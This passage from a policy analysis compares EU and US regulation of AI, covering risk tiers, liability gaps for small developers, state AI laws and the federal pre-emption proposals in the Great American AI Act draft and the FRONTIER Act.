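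The older part of the act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It prohibits a few, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. It classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Developers must also ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to a machine.

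Even in Europe, the law imposes few or no AI-specific duties for most AI. When it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. Lawmakers left out spam filters and video games on purpose, so it is hard to call their exclusion a gap.

The United States has no such tiers at the national level. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* reports that the White House, in its March 2026 policy framework, prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator. Regulating AI falls mostly to sector regulators, consumer protection law and product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. States have added their own laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that a tech trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

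The table applies both systems to three products.

| Product | Frontier duties | Other US law | Other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that rejects older applicants | None | Age discrimination law, some state AI laws | Equality and data protection law, with high-risk duties to follow |
| Medical chatbot built on a frontier model | Only for the model's developer | Device rules if the company markets it for diagnosis or treatment, consumer protection, product liability | Device rules and usually high-risk duties if the company markets it as a medical device, product liability |
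| Small open model that a criminal uses for hacking | None | Criminal law against the hacker, very little for the developer | Criminal law against the hacker, copyright policy and training-data summary for the developer |

American law clearly applies to hiring tools that discriminate by age. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software makers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that applicants could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools, and in 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants across the country.

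Discrimination by hiring software is hard to detect. An applicant discovered iTutorGroup's age screening only by applying twice with different birth dates. Most rejected applicants never learn that software made the decision, let alone why, so they have no evidence to take to court.

A duty to test the tool before selling it would help. The EU's AI Act includes one, but amendments in 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Until then, European applicants rely on equality law and the right to challenge fully automated decisions. This gives them more protection than most Americans have, but less than the act was meant to provide.

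American states have both tightened and loosened AI regulation. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 with safeguards for AI in employment and consumer systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports. That month, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, the broadest in the country, with a version based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC told Broadband Breakfast that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

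The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general chatbot whose maker says it does not give medical advice usually falls outside those rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. European device law also depends on the maker's stated purpose and has a similar gap.

Other laws cover part of the AI development that narrow limits leave out. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely its software made things up. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the makers of the Character.AI chatbot over her son's suicide, on the theory that the app was a defective product. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, expressly treats software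 as a product.

The critics are closest to being right about the small open model. A hacker who uses one to attack a hospital or bank commits a crime in almost every country, and hospitals and banks have legal duties to protect their data. But the developer, who could have tested the model before publishing it, has almost no legal obligations.

The EU does only slightly better. Unless the Commission designates it individually, an openly released model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, neither of which addresses hacking. The new product liability directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

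Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a startup with $5 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the startup's expected payment is at most $5,000 (0.001 × $5 million). A rational owner would therefore refuse to spend $10,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk, while a company worth $1 trillion would buy it because it could be made to pay for all the damage.

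General law therefore covers many everyday harms reasonably well, but it is poorly suited to a rare disaster caused by a small company, and narrow frontier laws exempt small companies. A Senate proposal might help a little. WLRN, citing Politico, reports that drafts of a bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. But a startup could still lack the money to pay for the damage from a disaster unless the law also required insurance.

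### How a national law could widen the gap

Pre-emption is a national law's power to override state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws by saying so in a statute, or courts can infer pre-emption when obeying both laws is impossible or a state law obstructs the federal one. A federal "floor" sets minimum duties and lets states add more, while a "ceiling" prevents states from adding stricter ones.

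The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan, went further than the FRONTIER Act, which was based on it. The table compares the two with the outline Trahan released in November.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model | New duties on AI developers for frontier-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
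| State laws kept | General laws, rules on AI after deployment | General laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protection of minors, state purchasing | More protective state laws as well |
| Duration | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date | Full text not yet published |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", which would include training, testing and design. The draft would probably have overridden the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its text and its sponsors' account suggest this, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override such laws. The same article quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, as saying that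 the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A national law widens the gap when it removes a state duty without replacing it. The June draft would have done this. Its pre-emption of state duties covered models of every size, but its frontier duties applied only to developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A startup could therefore have been released from state duties without taking on any federal ones.

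This would have affected existing California laws that are not about catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, which covers marking AI-generated content.

Under the draft, a state could still have required employers to tell applicants about a hiring tool, but probably could not have required the tool's developer to test the underlying model for age bias before release. Rules on how a medical chatbot talks to patients would have been more likely to stand than rules on how its developer trained it. A state could not have required hacking tests before anyone published an open model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws mix duties before and after release, so courts would have had to decide clause by clause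 which duties could stand.

The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Act's clause targets closely related state laws such as SB 53. But the clause refers to "AI developers", not just frontier developers. If a state required catastrophic-risk reports from developers above 10^25, a company could argue that Congress had already settled who must report. The company might also dispute the meaning of "new" obligations, since SB 53 was in force before the bill existed.

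Timing could create a temporary gap in regulation. The U.S. House text gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law in 2027, a company might go a year without having to provide a framework under either California or federal law. Congress could fix this with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

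ARI also warns that loose drafting could extend the pre-emption to state laws protecting patients and consumers, and it criticizes the bill for giving employees no way to report violations. California's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force, because they are not about transparency, audits or incident reports, but most states have no equivalent.

A narrow national law can also reduce the gap in regulation. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act early in 2027 and developers arranged audits promptly, the act would require audits a year or more before Illinois could enforce its own audit requirement. It would also create an emergency power that no state has. Covering the other 47 states would add less than it seems, because Brookings expects companies to follow California's rules everywhere rather than vary their safety practices by state.

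Trahan now proposes turning the ceiling into a floor, which would solve most of these problems. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, a company could argue that the federal package was stronger overall. Comparing the laws duty by duty would avoid that argument.

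States also face federal pressure without any new statute. A Utah bill with the same 10^26 limit as California's passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the June draft's freeze. At a December debate, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

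### The case for narrow scope

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If a safety framework, tests and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for a startup that earns $1 million. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argued at the December debate that inconsistent rules could drive smaller services out of some states.

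CCIA estimates that one national rulebook would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed rather than measured. The estimate is for replacing state laws and doesn't show where a national law should set its limits, since a broad national rulebook would be just as uniform as a narrow one.

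Critics can reasonably reply that some duties cost much less than others. Reporting a serious incident costs almost nothing until one happens, and a startup can run a standard set of hacking tests for much less than a full risk program. SB 53 partly reflects this by giving frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue only light duties. The compute limit is a sharper cutoff. Brookings mentions the worry that developers will stay just below it. This would be easy for a developer near the limit, because a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is practically as good as one trained with 10^26. It would not work for companies at the frontier, which need several times as much compute.

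Regulators also have limited capacity. The European Commission's 36 evaluators could not examine thousands of models, and a regulator that tried might miss the few dangerous ones. Critics of narrow limits answer that most law works without examining every product in advance. Discrimination agencies, for example, mostly wait for complaints. But complaints work only when victims know what happened to them, so a hiring tool needs disclosure or testing more than another regulator.

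The strongest argument for narrow scope is that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. If those models gain an ability four to seven months before open models do, testing at a handful of companies can give everyone else advance warning. Regulators could then leave small developers alone and use those months to prepare hospitals, banks and software makers.

That time is more useful against cyberattacks than against new pathogens, which need vaccines. Mozilla, for example, could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would make the attacks that GLM-5.3 produced less effective, whoever trained the model. But the warning helps only if someone passes it on. SB 53's summaries on internal use are confidential and the White House's cyber threshold is secret, so a hospital may learn of a new attack capability only when an open model already has it.

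The warning would also have to lead to a rule for later models. Under a modest rule, anyone publishing a model with hacking or biological abilities close to last year's frontier would have to test it first and share the results, whatever the model's size. The rule would cover few startups, because few build such models. It would be hard to enforce against Z.ai or Moonshot, which are in China. Better defenses would do more about those companies' models than a lower compute limit would.
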